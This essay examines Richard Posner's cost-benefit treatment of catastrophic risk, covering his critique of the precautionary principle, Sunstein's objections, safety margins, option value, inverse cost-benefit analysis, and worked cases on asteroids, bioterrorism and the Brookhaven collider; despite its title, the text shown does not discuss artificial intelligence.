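# Richard Posner on Catastrophic Risk: The Precautionary Principle, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Artificial Intelligence

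## The precautionary principle and Posner's objection to it

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with hazards when the science is not yet settled. Its everyday form is "better safe than sorry". Since the early 1980s, diplomats and environmental groups have written versions of it into many international documents, and the European Union's treaty names it as the basis of environmental policy. Its chief rival is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's costs with its benefits, expressing both in money as far as possible. American presidents since the 1980s have required federal agencies to make that comparison for major regulations. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Many Europeans supported strict rules for genetically modified crops on the grounds that nobody knew the consequences, while many Americans opposed such rules because they judged the likely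 benefits to be far larger than the likely harms.

Richard Posner, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago from 1981 to 2017 and a founder of the economic analysis of law, favoured cost-benefit analysis even for the hazards where it looks least promising. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) deals with events that could end civilisation or kill everyone. In *The Japanese Catastrophe*, a blog post about that year's earthquake and reactor accident, Posner (2011) defined a catastrophic risk as one in which a very large loss has a very low probability, or an unknown probability that people believe to be low. The low probability matters to him because policy is easier when a disaster looks likely, since people will work hard to avert it.

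The book's four chapters cover what the risks are, why so little is done about them, how to evaluate them, and which institutions to reform (Joseph St. Cyr, *Natural Resources Journal*, 2006). Posner argues mainly from four cases: an asteroid impact, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism. The accelerator accident would begin with a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts the matter it touches and could shrink the Earth to a sphere about a hundred metres across. Posner holds that all four risks get too little attention for their size. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, a 2008 chapter that restates much of the book, he noted that NASA had a budget of more than $10 billion and spent $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids. He blames politicians' short horizons, officials who ignore anything below a certain threshold, and small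 countries that hope to free-ride on large ones. He also argues that people stop listening after enough false prophecies of doom, an explanation Stone (2005) highlights in *Anti-Prognostication*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long and often scathing review, found the charge of neglect persuasive but thought the book's common method too thin to support its conclusions.

### How cost-benefit analysis handles a disaster

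The basic quantity is expected cost, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In his post on Japan, Posner supposed that a magnitude 9 earthquake would cost $100 billion and had a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, which makes the expected cost $1 billion a year. A protective measure is worth buying only if it reduces the expected cost by more than its own price, so a measure that costs $1 billion a year or more is not worth buying. Few measures remove all of the expected cost, so most would have to cost less than that. Doing nothing can therefore be the best policy towards a terrible event if the event is unlikely enough and prevention is expensive enough. Posner accepts this conclusion, but many defenders of precaution find it hard to accept.

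Most of the loss in a catastrophe is death, so cost-benefit analysis has to put a dollar value on lives. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks. In Posner's example, someone is willing to pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which implies a "value of a statistical life" of $7 million ($70 divided by 0.00001). If 100,000 people each pay $70 to remove that risk, they pay $7 million in total and save one life on average. The figure is not the sum for which anyone would agree to die. The evidence comes largely from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, which is a weakness because workers may not know the danger or may have no other job to go to. Posner adds that most of the studies cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and nobody can be sure that the figure holds for the far smaller risks in his book.

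Discounting means counting a future gain or loss for less than a present one. At 7 percent a year, a rate that American agencies long used, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 today. The agencies applied the same rate to lives, so preventing 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years from now counted as preventing 260 today. At that rate, 1,000 deaths a hundred years from now count as about one. Posner points out that a loss of $1 a year for ever has a present value of $1 divided by the rate. At 4 percent that is $25, the same as counting the losses of the next twenty-five years in full and ignoring all later ones. At 1 percent the period is a century. He leans towards the lower rate, and remarks that most people care at least somewhat about the centuries after that.

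These calculations require a probability. Economists speak of risk when someone can estimate the probability with confidence, and of uncertainty when nobody can. Asteroid impacts are a case of risk, because craters and telescope observations give a rough frequency for each size of impact. Posner treats abrupt warming as a case of uncertainty, writing that no probability, high or low, can be attached to it. Some theorists deny that uncertainty of this kind exists, because one can always make a person choose between bets and infer a probability from the choices. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and then Posner's colleague at the University of Chicago, answers that a probability obtained this way doesn't count as knowledge unless theory or repeated experience supports it.

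### Weak and strong versions

Much of the disagreement over the precautionary principle arises because the name covers at least two rules. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2002) collects statements of the principle. A ministerial declaration from a 1990 United Nations conference for Europe states that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 repeats this formula but adds "cost-effective" before "measures". This is the weak precautionary principle, which rejects uncertainty about a harm as a reason to do nothing but leaves open whether and how to act.

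The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, goes much further. It declares that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects of some activities, "the activities should not proceed". The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and adds that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Together these texts express the strong precautionary principle, under which an activity that may cause serious harm must not go ahead until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein, like almost everyone else, does not object to the weak principle. Both objections that follow are to the strong principle, though Posner's also applies to the weak one.

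### Posner's complaint and Sunstein's

Posner spends only a few pages on the precautionary principle, and his reviewers report his wording differently. Parson has him calling it "too squishy". Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, an essay that reviews the book, quotes the word "sponginess" and cites page 140, so that word is safer to attribute to him. Either way, his objection is roughly that the principle is too vague to guide public decisions, because it doesn't specify how grave the possible harm must be, how good the evidence must be, or how much may be spent on precaution. Officials can temper it into something sensible by weighing the harm against the cost of avoiding it and giving the harm some extra weight, but the principle is then a risk-averse form of cost-benefit analysis rather than an alternative to it.

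The word "incoherent", which readers easily credit to Posner, belongs to Sunstein. He uses it in the 2005 essay and again, of the principle's strongest forms, in *Precautions & nature*. In the essay he even marks the difference. It is tempting, he writes, to say with Posner that the idea is too vague to guide anyone, but the most serious problem lies elsewhere. (Posner commented on a draft of that essay, so he had the chance to correct the account of his view.) Sunstein's own argument is a short deduction:

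1. The strong principle forbids any step that may cause serious harm, until someone has shown the step to be safe.
2. In the cases that matter, every available step may cause serious harm. That goes for regulating and for doing nothing.
3. Nobody can show in advance that any of these steps is safe.
4. The strong principle therefore forbids all of them, and a rule that forbids every option guides no one.

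The argument depends on the second premise, which Sunstein supports in several ways. A ban pushes people towards substitutes that carry their own dangers, as happened when the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos. A ban also removes benefits, including some health benefits. And regulation costs money that people would otherwise have spent partly on staying well. One estimate is that every $7 million of expenditure leads to one statistical death, and another puts the figure at $15 million. Economists dispute those numbers, but this hardly matters for Sunstein's purpose, because the strong principle applies without proof of harm, so even a contested risk from regulation is enough to trigger it.

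Sunstein gives a psychological explanation for why so many people still find the principle helpful. They feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, think of nature as benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. Because they overlook most of the risks, the principle seems to offer guidance.

Sunstein's and Posner's objections, though often paired, make conflicting assumptions about how precise the principle is. Sunstein has to take it literally, as a rule precise enough to forbid things, while Posner objects that it lacks that precision. Sunstein is right about the text of the World Charter if it is applied to the letter, and Posner is right about the looser idea that officials invoke when they cite precaution to support a decision.

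### DDT

Sunstein's best example is the insecticide DDT, which many governments banned or restricted to protect birds and people. He points out that in poor countries, a ban takes away what appears to be the most effective weapon against malaria. The strong principle forbids spraying, because spraying may do serious harm and nobody has shown it to be safe. It forbids the ban for the same reason, and ruling out both options is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

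A defender of the principle can reply that the World Charter and the Wingspread text both refer to activities, and that withdrawing a chemical is not an activity in the sense they intend. On that reading the principle does lead to a decision, which is to ban DDT, but it leaves out the people who will catch malaria. The charge of paralysis therefore holds only if the rule covers bans as well as products. If it covers only products, the better objection is that it is one-sided. Sunstein makes that objection too when he writes that the principle seems to guide people mainly because they look at one part of the situation. For a minister of health, a one-sided rule may be worse than a paralysed one, because it will actually lead to decisions.

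Posner's objection looks different when applied to the same case. The principle leaves unclear how much harm to birds is serious, how strong the evidence must be, and whether spraying the inside walls of a house is the same activity as dusting a cotton field from the air. One official could cite it to prohibit both uses, and another could cite it to permit spraying in houses. Officials using cost-benefit analysis would at least know to find out how many deaths each use prevents, how many it causes and what the alternatives cost. Rough numbers would be enough to distinguish the two uses. The Stockholm Convention, the 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, does distinguish them. It restricts DDT but lets countries go on using it against disease-carrying insects, while affirming the Rio Declaration's precautionary approach, which is the weak version of the principle.

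DDT is an easy case for Posner's side, however, because malaria deaths can be counted. The numbers in his own four cases are much less reliable. The accelerator case depends on the benefit of the research and the probability of disaster, and Parson calls both figures "profoundly squishy". By Parson's account, Posner finds the same fault in the precautionary principle.

### What the defenders answer

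One reply is that a burden of proof is a usable rule. Courts apply one every day, and American drug law requires a manufacturer to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. These rules don't paralyse anyone, because the law specifies who must produce the evidence and what happens if they fail. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the strong principle can never work, but a weaker answer to Posner, because a burden of proof is only as definite as its standard of proof, and the Wingspread Declaration doesn't supply one. Drug regulators do have a standard, but they arrive at it by weighing risks against benefits, which is why they tolerate side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill. Their caution also harms people, including patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval.

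Another reply is that ruin differs in kind from a forgone gain. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue in their book *Priceless* that regulators should look to the worst case and, if it is bad enough, act aggressively even at the risk of wasting money, which a society can recover from. They point to the Cold War, when the United States armed itself against the worst case without waiting for a probability. Sunstein objects that they overlook the dangers that regulation itself creates. But he concedes that where nobody can assign probabilities, regulators might do well to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

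The philosopher Rupert Read, Nassim Nicholas Taleb and others put the argument in mathematical form in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. If an activity carries a chance *p* of ending everything each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37 percent, and of lasting five thousand, below 1 percent. Averaging gains against losses makes sense only if someone survives the losses to collect the gains. The paper therefore confines the principle to harm that is irreversible and could spread through the whole system, and leaves local harms to ordinary risk management.

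That restriction greatly weakens Sunstein's deduction. Banning asbestos may lead to deaths, but it doesn't risk extinction, so a principle that applies only to ruin will rarely rule out every option. The arithmetic, however, holds only if the danger recurs every year and never shrinks, and a society that learns may reduce *p*. The rule also requires a cut-off. Even supporters of large accelerators admit, according to Parson, that nobody can definitively exclude a doomsday accident, and if every probability above zero counts, the rule forbids far more than its proponents want. Choosing the cut-off means deciding how much safety is worth, which again requires weighing costs against benefits. Asteroids are a separate problem for any rule that puts the burden of proof on activities. They don't result from an activity, so such a rule gives no one a reason to look for them, whereas an expected-cost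 calculation does.

The simplest reply is to retreat to the weak version of the principle. It forbids nothing, so Sunstein's argument does not apply to it, and Sunstein himself says that no reasonable person could object to it. But the weak version does not answer Posner's complaint, because it does not specify how much a government should do. Posner and the principle's defenders barely disagree about its actual content. He wants a tax on greenhouse-gas emissions now, largely because of the risk of abrupt warming, to which he will not assign a probability, and the Rio Declaration calls for this kind of action under uncertainty. He denies, however, that anyone could use the principle to decide how high the tax should be. Parson points out that Posner's book gives no figure for it either.

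## The safety margin Posner adds

Posner thought that ordinary cost-benefit analysis had to be modified to deal with catastrophes. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* announced that his lecture in Washington would explain how. In the book he calls the method "an indispensable step in rational decision making", but Sunstein (2005) notes that he doesn't claim decisions should rest on it alone. One of his modifications, which appears in the third chapter under the heading "A modest version of the precautionary principle", keeps part of the principle he criticised.

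Parson summarises Posner's argument, which starts from evidence that the happiness of people in rich countries rises only weakly with their wealth. As they get richer, more of their extra spending goes to positional goods, which they value for status. A house bigger than the neighbours' is one example, and nobody gains if every house grows. People are also reluctant to gamble with a long and healthy life. Posner infers that raising consumption above today's rich-world level would add little to human welfare, and that such growth is therefore unlikely to justify any catastrophic risk it brings.

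Sunstein summarizes Posner's view as cost-benefit analysis with a "margin of safety" against dangers of special concern. Posner's own label for it is "modest version."

### The margin as a formula

Posner states no formula, but his idea can be reconstructed as a rule. Take a precaution if

C < m × p × L

where C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, p is the probability of the loss that the precaution removes, and m is the safety margin. Plain cost-benefit analysis has m = 1. With m = 3, a government would pay up to three times the expected cost. As m grows without limit, the rule approves any precaution at any price unless p is exactly zero, which comes close to the strong principle's demand for proof of safety. One difference remains. If the precaution carries a catastrophic risk of its own, m multiplies that risk too, so even an enormous m leads to a choice, namely the option with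 the smaller expected catastrophe. The rule therefore escapes the paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong principle.

Posner's illustration of risk aversion shows that m is above 1 for a risk-averse person, but not how far above 1 it should be. He gave the example on his blog, and a reader copied the passage into the comments on Kieran Healy's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005). Someone who would rather pay $100 for certain than run a 1 percent risk of losing $9,999 is risk averse, because the expected cost of that risk is only $99.99. In the formula, this person has an m of 1.0001. Someone who would pay $500 to avoid the same risk is also risk averse, with an m of about 5.

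The book doesn't give the size of the margin either. Parson complains that Posner neither sharpens the approach nor makes clear when he is using it, and suggests it may be hidden in the estimates of costs and benefits. Parson considers the modest version "barely less" squishy than the original principle. The complaint is fair, and another of Posner's adjustments makes the problem worse. For probabilities of death below one in a million, he cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold. This is equivalent to setting m at 0.01 for the least likely disasters, which include the worst ones in the book.

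### How far the premises reach

The premises are about what people gain from growth, so strictly they are a reason to give benefits less weight. When the benefit is consumption, dividing it by m has the same effect on the result as multiplying the loss by m.

Research since 2004 has weakened the premise about happiness. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth collected more than 1.7 million reports of mood and satisfaction from about 33,000 working Americans, and found in 2021 that well-being kept rising with income well beyond $80,000 a year. It rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount and each additional dollar adds less than the last. Posner is right that an extra dollar does little for a rich person, but the evidence gives much less support to the idea that growth beyond rich-world levels does almost nothing.

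The ordinary calculation may also include part of the margin already. If rich people gain little from extra spending, they should be willing to give up a lot of it for safety, and economists' estimates of the value of a statistical life will reflect that. Multiplying the loss again would count the same fact twice. Status spending is an exception. A worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job falls behind the neighbours in status, but a regulation that makes everyone slightly poorer and safer leaves the ranking unchanged. Sunstein and the economist Robert Frank argued in 2001 that studies of individual choices therefore understate what people would pay for safety if they all paid together. This seems a good reason to set m somewhat above 1, but hardly a reason to set it at 100.

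Very small risks would need a margin of that order. At $7 million a life, a one-in-a-billion chance of everyone's death costs each person 0.7 cents. A technology worth $1 to each person therefore passes the test unless m exceeds about 140. One could still reject the technology by arguing that extinction is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it also prevents all later lives. That argument is serious, but it has nothing to do with happiness or status goods.

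Posner's premises give no reason for a safety margin when the benefit of a technology is lives saved. Suppose a line of biological research would save 100,000 lives a year but carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a billion people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, so the research passes with m = 1, and only a margin above 10 would stop it. The patients are not buying status goods, and their aversion to losing a long healthy life counts as much as that of the epidemic's victims. The example is plausible, since Parson points out that the science a bioterrorist would need is tightly linked with beneficial uses.

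Posner's argument does not cover poor countries, because he confines it to consumption above the rich-world level. Extra income in a poor country buys food, clean water and medicine. One study that Sunstein cites suggests that a regulation causes twice as many deaths if it reduces the wealth of the poorest fifth of a population rather than the richest fifth. But a catastrophic risk is usually worldwide, and so is the restriction that would prevent it. A global limit on some crop or source of energy, with m chosen for people who already have plenty, would impose on the poor a safety margin that the evidence supports only for the rich.

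### Keeping a choice open

More basically, nobody can calculate m × p × L without knowing p, whatever the value of m. Posner names no probability for abrupt warming, so he cannot use the margin to decide how much to spend on it. He relies instead on irreversibility.

An irreversible loss is not necessarily a large one. A country that loses half its factories in a war may rebuild them within twenty years. The extinction of an obscure frog is a far smaller loss, but nobody can reverse it. If people will know more in ten years, a step they can still take back is worth more than one they can't, even when the two look equally good today. Economists call this extra value option value, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell later at a price fixed now.

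Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so emissions are hard to reverse. The George W. Bush administration argued for waiting until the science was clearer. Posner replies, in what Sunstein calls a key passage, that modest cuts now amount to "purchasing an option to enable global warming to be stopped or slowed" at a lower cost later.

In an invented example, early cuts cost $3 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance that severe warming is on its way. Scientists will find out in ten years whether it is. Stopping it would then cost $40 billion for a country that had started early and $100 billion for one that hadn't. If the warming turns out to be mild, neither country spends any more. Starting early therefore costs $3 billion and has a 10 percent chance of saving $60 billion, an expected saving of $6 billion. The early cuts are worth making even though they will probably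 prove unnecessary, and the calculation includes no safety margin, since m is 1 throughout.

It does contain a probability, though. With these figures, the early cuts stop being worthwhile once the chance of severe warming falls below 5 percent. Posner need not name a number, but he has to believe the chance is above some such threshold. Sunstein remarks that Posner's balancing on climate lacks "a transparent structure". Opponents of cost-benefit analysis welcomed the gap. The Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), a note recommending Heinzerling's review of the book, cited Posner as evidence of the method's limits while acknowledging that he remained committed to it in principle.

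Precautions can be irreversible too. A sudden high tax on emissions would lead firms to scrap power stations with decades of use left, and they could not recover the money they had invested. For this reason, Parson wants the tax phased in, with a credible commitment to raise it later. Option value therefore favours flexibility, which often means an early and moderate start, and it doesn't always favour the environment.

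### Sunstein's narrower principles

After rejecting the strong precautionary principle, Sunstein proposed three replacements that are easy to confuse with Posner's margin. Under the first, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle from his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), officials who face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability should follow maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This requires no estimate of expected cost, which is the quantity Posner's margin adjusts. The principle would apply directly to abrupt warming as Posner describes it, but he argues from options instead.

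Maximin has well-known faults. Suppose one policy could at worst lose $60 billion and at best gain $1 trillion, while another could at worst lose $50 billion and at best break even. Maximin picks the second, giving up a possible $1 trillion gain to avoid losing an additional $10 billion. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected that the rule assumes infinite risk aversion, and Harsanyi added that anyone who lived by it could never cross a street. Sunstein answers that people who cross streets have a fair idea of the odds. Ignoring known odds would be absurd, but maximin is meant for cases where the odds are unknown. Critics who reply that there are always odds are denying that uncertainty exists, and Sunstein does not accept that denial.

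Sunstein also addresses the objection that maximin is trivial because it appeals only when the worst case is dreadful and avoiding it costs little, and nobody needs a theory to act in such cases. He accepts that the rule suits only a limited class of problems but thinks that class includes real ones. He wants officials to consider what a precaution costs and what dangers it creates, so his version is much milder than maximin alone. It is also harder to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis, since someone still has to judge when avoiding the worst case costs too much.

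Sunstein's article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments should pay a premium to keep their options open. The principle essentially generalizes Posner's argument about warming, and it covers losses far short of catastrophe, such as the loss of the frog.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, comes closest to the safety margin. He recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two are arguments for what plain cost-benefit analysis already recommends, so they would bring a negligent government up to m = 1 but not beyond it. Posner also uses both to explain why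 governments neglect catastrophes, but his modest version is meant to go beyond expected cost, and it rests on a claim about how little the rich gain from growth. The economist Martin Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, gave a reason for extra caution that doesn't depend on that claim. Because limited data reveal so little about extreme outcomes, he argued, uncertainty about the scale of the damage could outweigh everything else in the calculation, including discounting.

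### "Better safe than sorry"

In December 2005, during the American debate over secret government wiretapping, Posner answered readers' questions on the *Washington Post*'s website. One reader suspected that a car was more likely to kill him than a terrorist was, and asked whether the government should ban cars. Posner replied that nobody can quantify the probability of a nuclear, smallpox or sarin attack, but that this does not make it small. He wrote that "for all we know, it's great", and that it was "better safe than sorry".

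Healy, a sociologist, accused him of abandoning the method that had made him famous. He compared the reply with a 2004 passage in which Posner used numbers to defend preventive war. In Posner's example, an enemy attack has a probability of 0.5 and would cost 100, so its expected cost is 50. Spending 15 on defence would lower the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A strike today would cost 5 and remove the danger, so it is justified. Healy wondered whether Posner chose when to use probabilities based on the state of the evidence or on the policy he already favoured. The economist John Quiggin added that "better safe than sorry" is simply the precautionary principle, for which Posner had shown no sympathy "until now".

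Quiggin overlooked the modest version, which Posner had published the year before. Other readers defended Posner. One pointed out that the war figures were a classroom illustration, and that there is a long statistical record for car deaths but none for dirty bombs. Another thought the reply only drew the usual distinction between risk and uncertainty. Posner's writing on climate also counts against Healy's suspicion, because he used the same reasoning to support a carbon tax that the Bush administration opposed. Posner was also right that an unquantified risk may be large. In *Uncertainty* (2011), the law professor Daniel Farber criticises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the opposite error of refusing to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

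But the reply applies Posner's own view poorly. It considers the danger on only one side. A reader who otherwise defended him objected that giving the government more power is risky too. Parson found a similar imbalance in the book, where Posner criticises civil libertarians for neglecting security but does not hold advocates of security to the same standard on liberty. The modest version does not correct this. It supports extra caution when people who are already rich would give up only a little extra consumption, but wiretapping takes away privacy and freedom from official abuse, which the evidence on wealth and happiness does not cover.

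## Calculating when the probability is unknown

A safety margin multiplies a probability, so it can't be used when the probability is unknown. In that case, Posner solves the expected-cost formula, C = P × L, for P. If a government spends C a year to prevent a disaster that would cost L, C divided by L is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected cost. Spending $1 billion a year against a possible loss of $100 billion implies a yearly probability of 1 in 100. In his 2008 chapter, Posner calls this "inverse cost-benefit analysis" and compares it to inferring a probability from an insurance premium.

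The result can be compared with whatever people do know about the real danger, though it does not itself estimate that danger. If the two are far apart, Posner takes the gap as a clue that society is spending too much or too little. The method is useful because a vague belief may be enough for the comparison. Someone who has no idea how likely an attack is may still feel sure that it is more likely than 1 in 500,000.

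That number comes from his bioterrorism example. The American government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent a biological attack. Posner supposes that the worst plausible attack would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the loss is $700 trillion, which he raises to $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion) because the death of a third of the population would do much other damage. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner admits that nobody knows the true probability but thinks this one is too low. Parson guesses that it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year.

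### The two-kilometre asteroid

Asteroids allow a better comparison because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. Posner assumes that an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people and, for the sake of argument, values each life at $2 million, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the problem, which implies a probability of about 1 in 750 million of such a strike in a given year.

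Reviewers disagree about the probability of an asteroid strike. In *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2005) reported from Posner's Washington lecture that astronomers put it between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. Stone, citing page 180 of the book, gives a British task force's estimate of 1 in 250,000. Parson and Insurance Journal (2017) give the same figure. Bailey's range almost certainly refers to a larger asteroid, since Parson writes that ten-kilometre objects strike every 50 to 100 million years, and objects of one to two kilometres every 100,000 to a million years.

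The discrepancy matters because the expected loss at 1 in 250,000 is $12 billion a year, about 3,000 times what NASA was spending, while on Bailey's figures it is only about 8 to 15 times that spending. A cruder calculation in Reason starts from the $70 that Posner's average American would pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Scaled down to the risk from asteroids, that becomes $3.50 a person, or about $1 billion a year nationally, which is a twelfth of Posner's figure but still about 250 times what NASA was spending.

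### The price of extinction

For risks below one in a million, Posner cuts the value of a life roughly a hundredfold, to $50,000. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would kill nearly everyone. He doubles the world's six billion people to twelve billion, as a rough allowance for future generations, which puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. NASA's spending of $4 million then implies a probability of 1 in 150 million. The actual probability is about 1 in 75 million, so the spending looks roughly right.

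But on these figures the death of everyone costs a fifth as much as the death of a quarter of the population. Parson calls the cut in the value of life Posner's "strangest proposal". Posner justifies it by the lack of studies of such tiny risks and by people's tendency to ignore them. Parson replies that a lack of studies is no evidence for a lower value, and that people often overestimate small risks they find dreadful or uncontrollable. People do pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but a constant value of life already accounts for that.

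Posner's formula doesn't support the cut either. As Stone reproduces it, what someone would pay to avoid a risk *r* is proportional to *r*/(1 − *r*)¹⁰. Dividing by *r* gives the value of life, which is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*)¹⁰. For Russian roulette, where *r* is 1 in 6, the value is about six times its level for small risks, which explains why nobody would play for a fee proportionate to the risk. But the value hardly changes for risks below 1 in 1,000.

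The cut also depends on the unit of time. Posner suggests elsewhere in the 2008 chapter that people could think about risks over a century, so that 1 in 75 million a year becomes 1 in 750,000. The asteroid is no more dangerous than before, but its probability is now above one in a million, so the value of a life should return to $2 million. That raises the price of extinction fortyfold, to $24 quadrillion. Since only the unit of time has changed, the price does not measure anything about extinction.

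Posner can answer that he made the cut to be conservative, and Parson agrees that removing it would strengthen the case for spending more. At $24 quadrillion, NASA's budget implies a probability of 1 in 6 billion, which is about 80 times too low, so the spending no longer looks sufficient.

The cut does more harm in the bioterrorism case, because there it makes the calculation confirm whatever each side already believed about the probability. Posner justifies using $7 million a life by saying he sees no convincing reason to put the attack's probability below 1 in 100,000. Anyone who accepts this already believes that 1 in 500,000 is too low. A sceptic who puts the probability below one in a million would have to use $50,000 a life. The 100 million deaths would then cost $5 trillion, the $2 billion budget would imply a probability of 1 in 2,500, and the sceptic would conclude that the government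 was spending far too much.

### The Brookhaven accelerator

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Some physicists feared it might produce a strangelet. Posner does an ordinary cost-benefit calculation for the collider, using a guessed probability of disaster. The collider cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run. Over ten years, discounted at 3 percent, the running costs come to $1.1 billion, for a total of $1.7 billion. Posner makes what he calls a "wild guess" that the research is worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the decade. If there were no risk of disaster, the net benefit would be $400 million.

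He then adds the cost of extinction, which he values at $600 trillion. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade after discounting. The project now fails the cost-benefit test because it costs society $100 million more than it is worth.

Two teams of physicists had tried to set an upper limit on the danger. They reasoned that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon and other unprotected bodies for billions of years without destroying them. A team at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year. Posner chose a figure between the two teams' limits, but Parson notes that he used an early draft of the Brookhaven assessment. Its middle estimate was 1 in 5 million, which the team later revised to 1 in 500,000. With every other number left as it was, the choice of probability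 decides the result:

| Yearly probability | Expected loss over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven, revised) | $10 billion | loss of about $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million | loss of $100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $10 million | gain of $390 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven, lowest) | $10,000 | gain of $400 million |

The project breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 12.5 million, which is very close to Posner's guess. At CERN's limit, the safety margin *m* would have to exceed about 40 to reverse the result, since 40 times $10 million is the $400 million net benefit. Posner's evidence about wealth and happiness does not justify a margin nearly that large. However, Parson reckons that restoring the ordinary value of life would raise the cost of extinction 40 to 100 times, so that even at CERN's limit the collider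 would at best break even.

The estimate of the benefits is no more certain. If the research is worth less than about $200 million a year, the collider fails the cost-benefit test even if it carries no risk. Posner suspects that the research is worth close to nothing to society because it mainly satisfies physicists' curiosity, and he sees no reason for taxpayers to fund it. Parson thinks others might defend a value of $1 billion a year, and the project would then pass easily, even using Posner's own probability of disaster.

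The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, asked Harvard's high-energy physicists whether Posner's calculation was on target, and they unanimously said no. Physicists have good reason to object to his probability. The teams' figures are upper limits, meaning that the evidence from the Moon cannot rule out anything smaller, and most experts think on theoretical grounds that the real danger is far below them. But Kent (2000) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that an upper limit is not very reassuring by itself. CERN's limit comes to 1 in 50 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and no ethics board would approve an experiment on that basis. The case for safety therefore has to rest mostly on the theoretical argument, which can enter Posner's calculation only through the choice of *p*.

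Stone correctly argues that each safe year of running the collider should lower the estimate of its danger. But a few safe years should lower it very little, because four safe years are almost certain whether the danger is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 500 million.

### A window instead of a number

Posner thought the numbers for a planned upgrade that would collide particles at up to forty times the rate were too uncertain even for this kind of calculation, so he turned to what he calls the tolerable-windows approach. Officials identify the levels of spending or precaution that would be clearly too low or clearly too high, and choose something in between. In an invented example, a disaster would cost $1 quadrillion, and its yearly probability is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The expected cost is then between $1 billion and $100 billion a year. Wherever the true probability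 lies in that range, a measure that removes the whole risk is worth buying at $500 million a year but not at $200 billion. The approach can't settle whether to buy it at $20 billion, because that price falls within the range of expected costs.

Posner concluded that Brookhaven should postpone the upgrade so that physicists could learn more. Waiting makes sense if it does little harm and research can narrow the range of probability estimates.

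St. Cyr lists two more of the book's suggestions. One is an information market, in which people would buy and sell predictions about a risk. The price would reflect what traders collectively believe, but officials would learn little from it about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a winning bet. The other is to compare the deaths a measure prevents with the deaths it causes, without putting a monetary value on them. This avoids the dispute over the value of life but still requires an estimate of the risk's probability.

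### Total and marginal spending

Parson objects mainly that inverse cost-benefit analysis compares total spending with total expected loss, when a sensible buyer would consider what the next dollar would achieve. Parson traces the method to a rule that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which people are negligent if they don't take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident times the harm. Posner himself had pointed out in 1972 that Hand's rule leads to the right amount of care when it compares marginal costs and benefits.

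The size of the error depends on how well spending works. Suppose that the probability falls with yearly spending E according to

P = k × E⁻ᵃ

where k is a constant and a measures how effective the spending is. If a = 1, doubling the spending halves the probability. Society wants to minimise the spending plus the expected loss, E + P × L. One more dollar lowers P by a × P/E, so it saves a × P × L/E dollars of expected loss. It is worth spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when

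E/L = a × P

Posner's test assumes that E/L should equal P, so it is right only if a = 1. If spending hardly affects the danger, both a and the best budget are close to zero, however bad the disaster would be.

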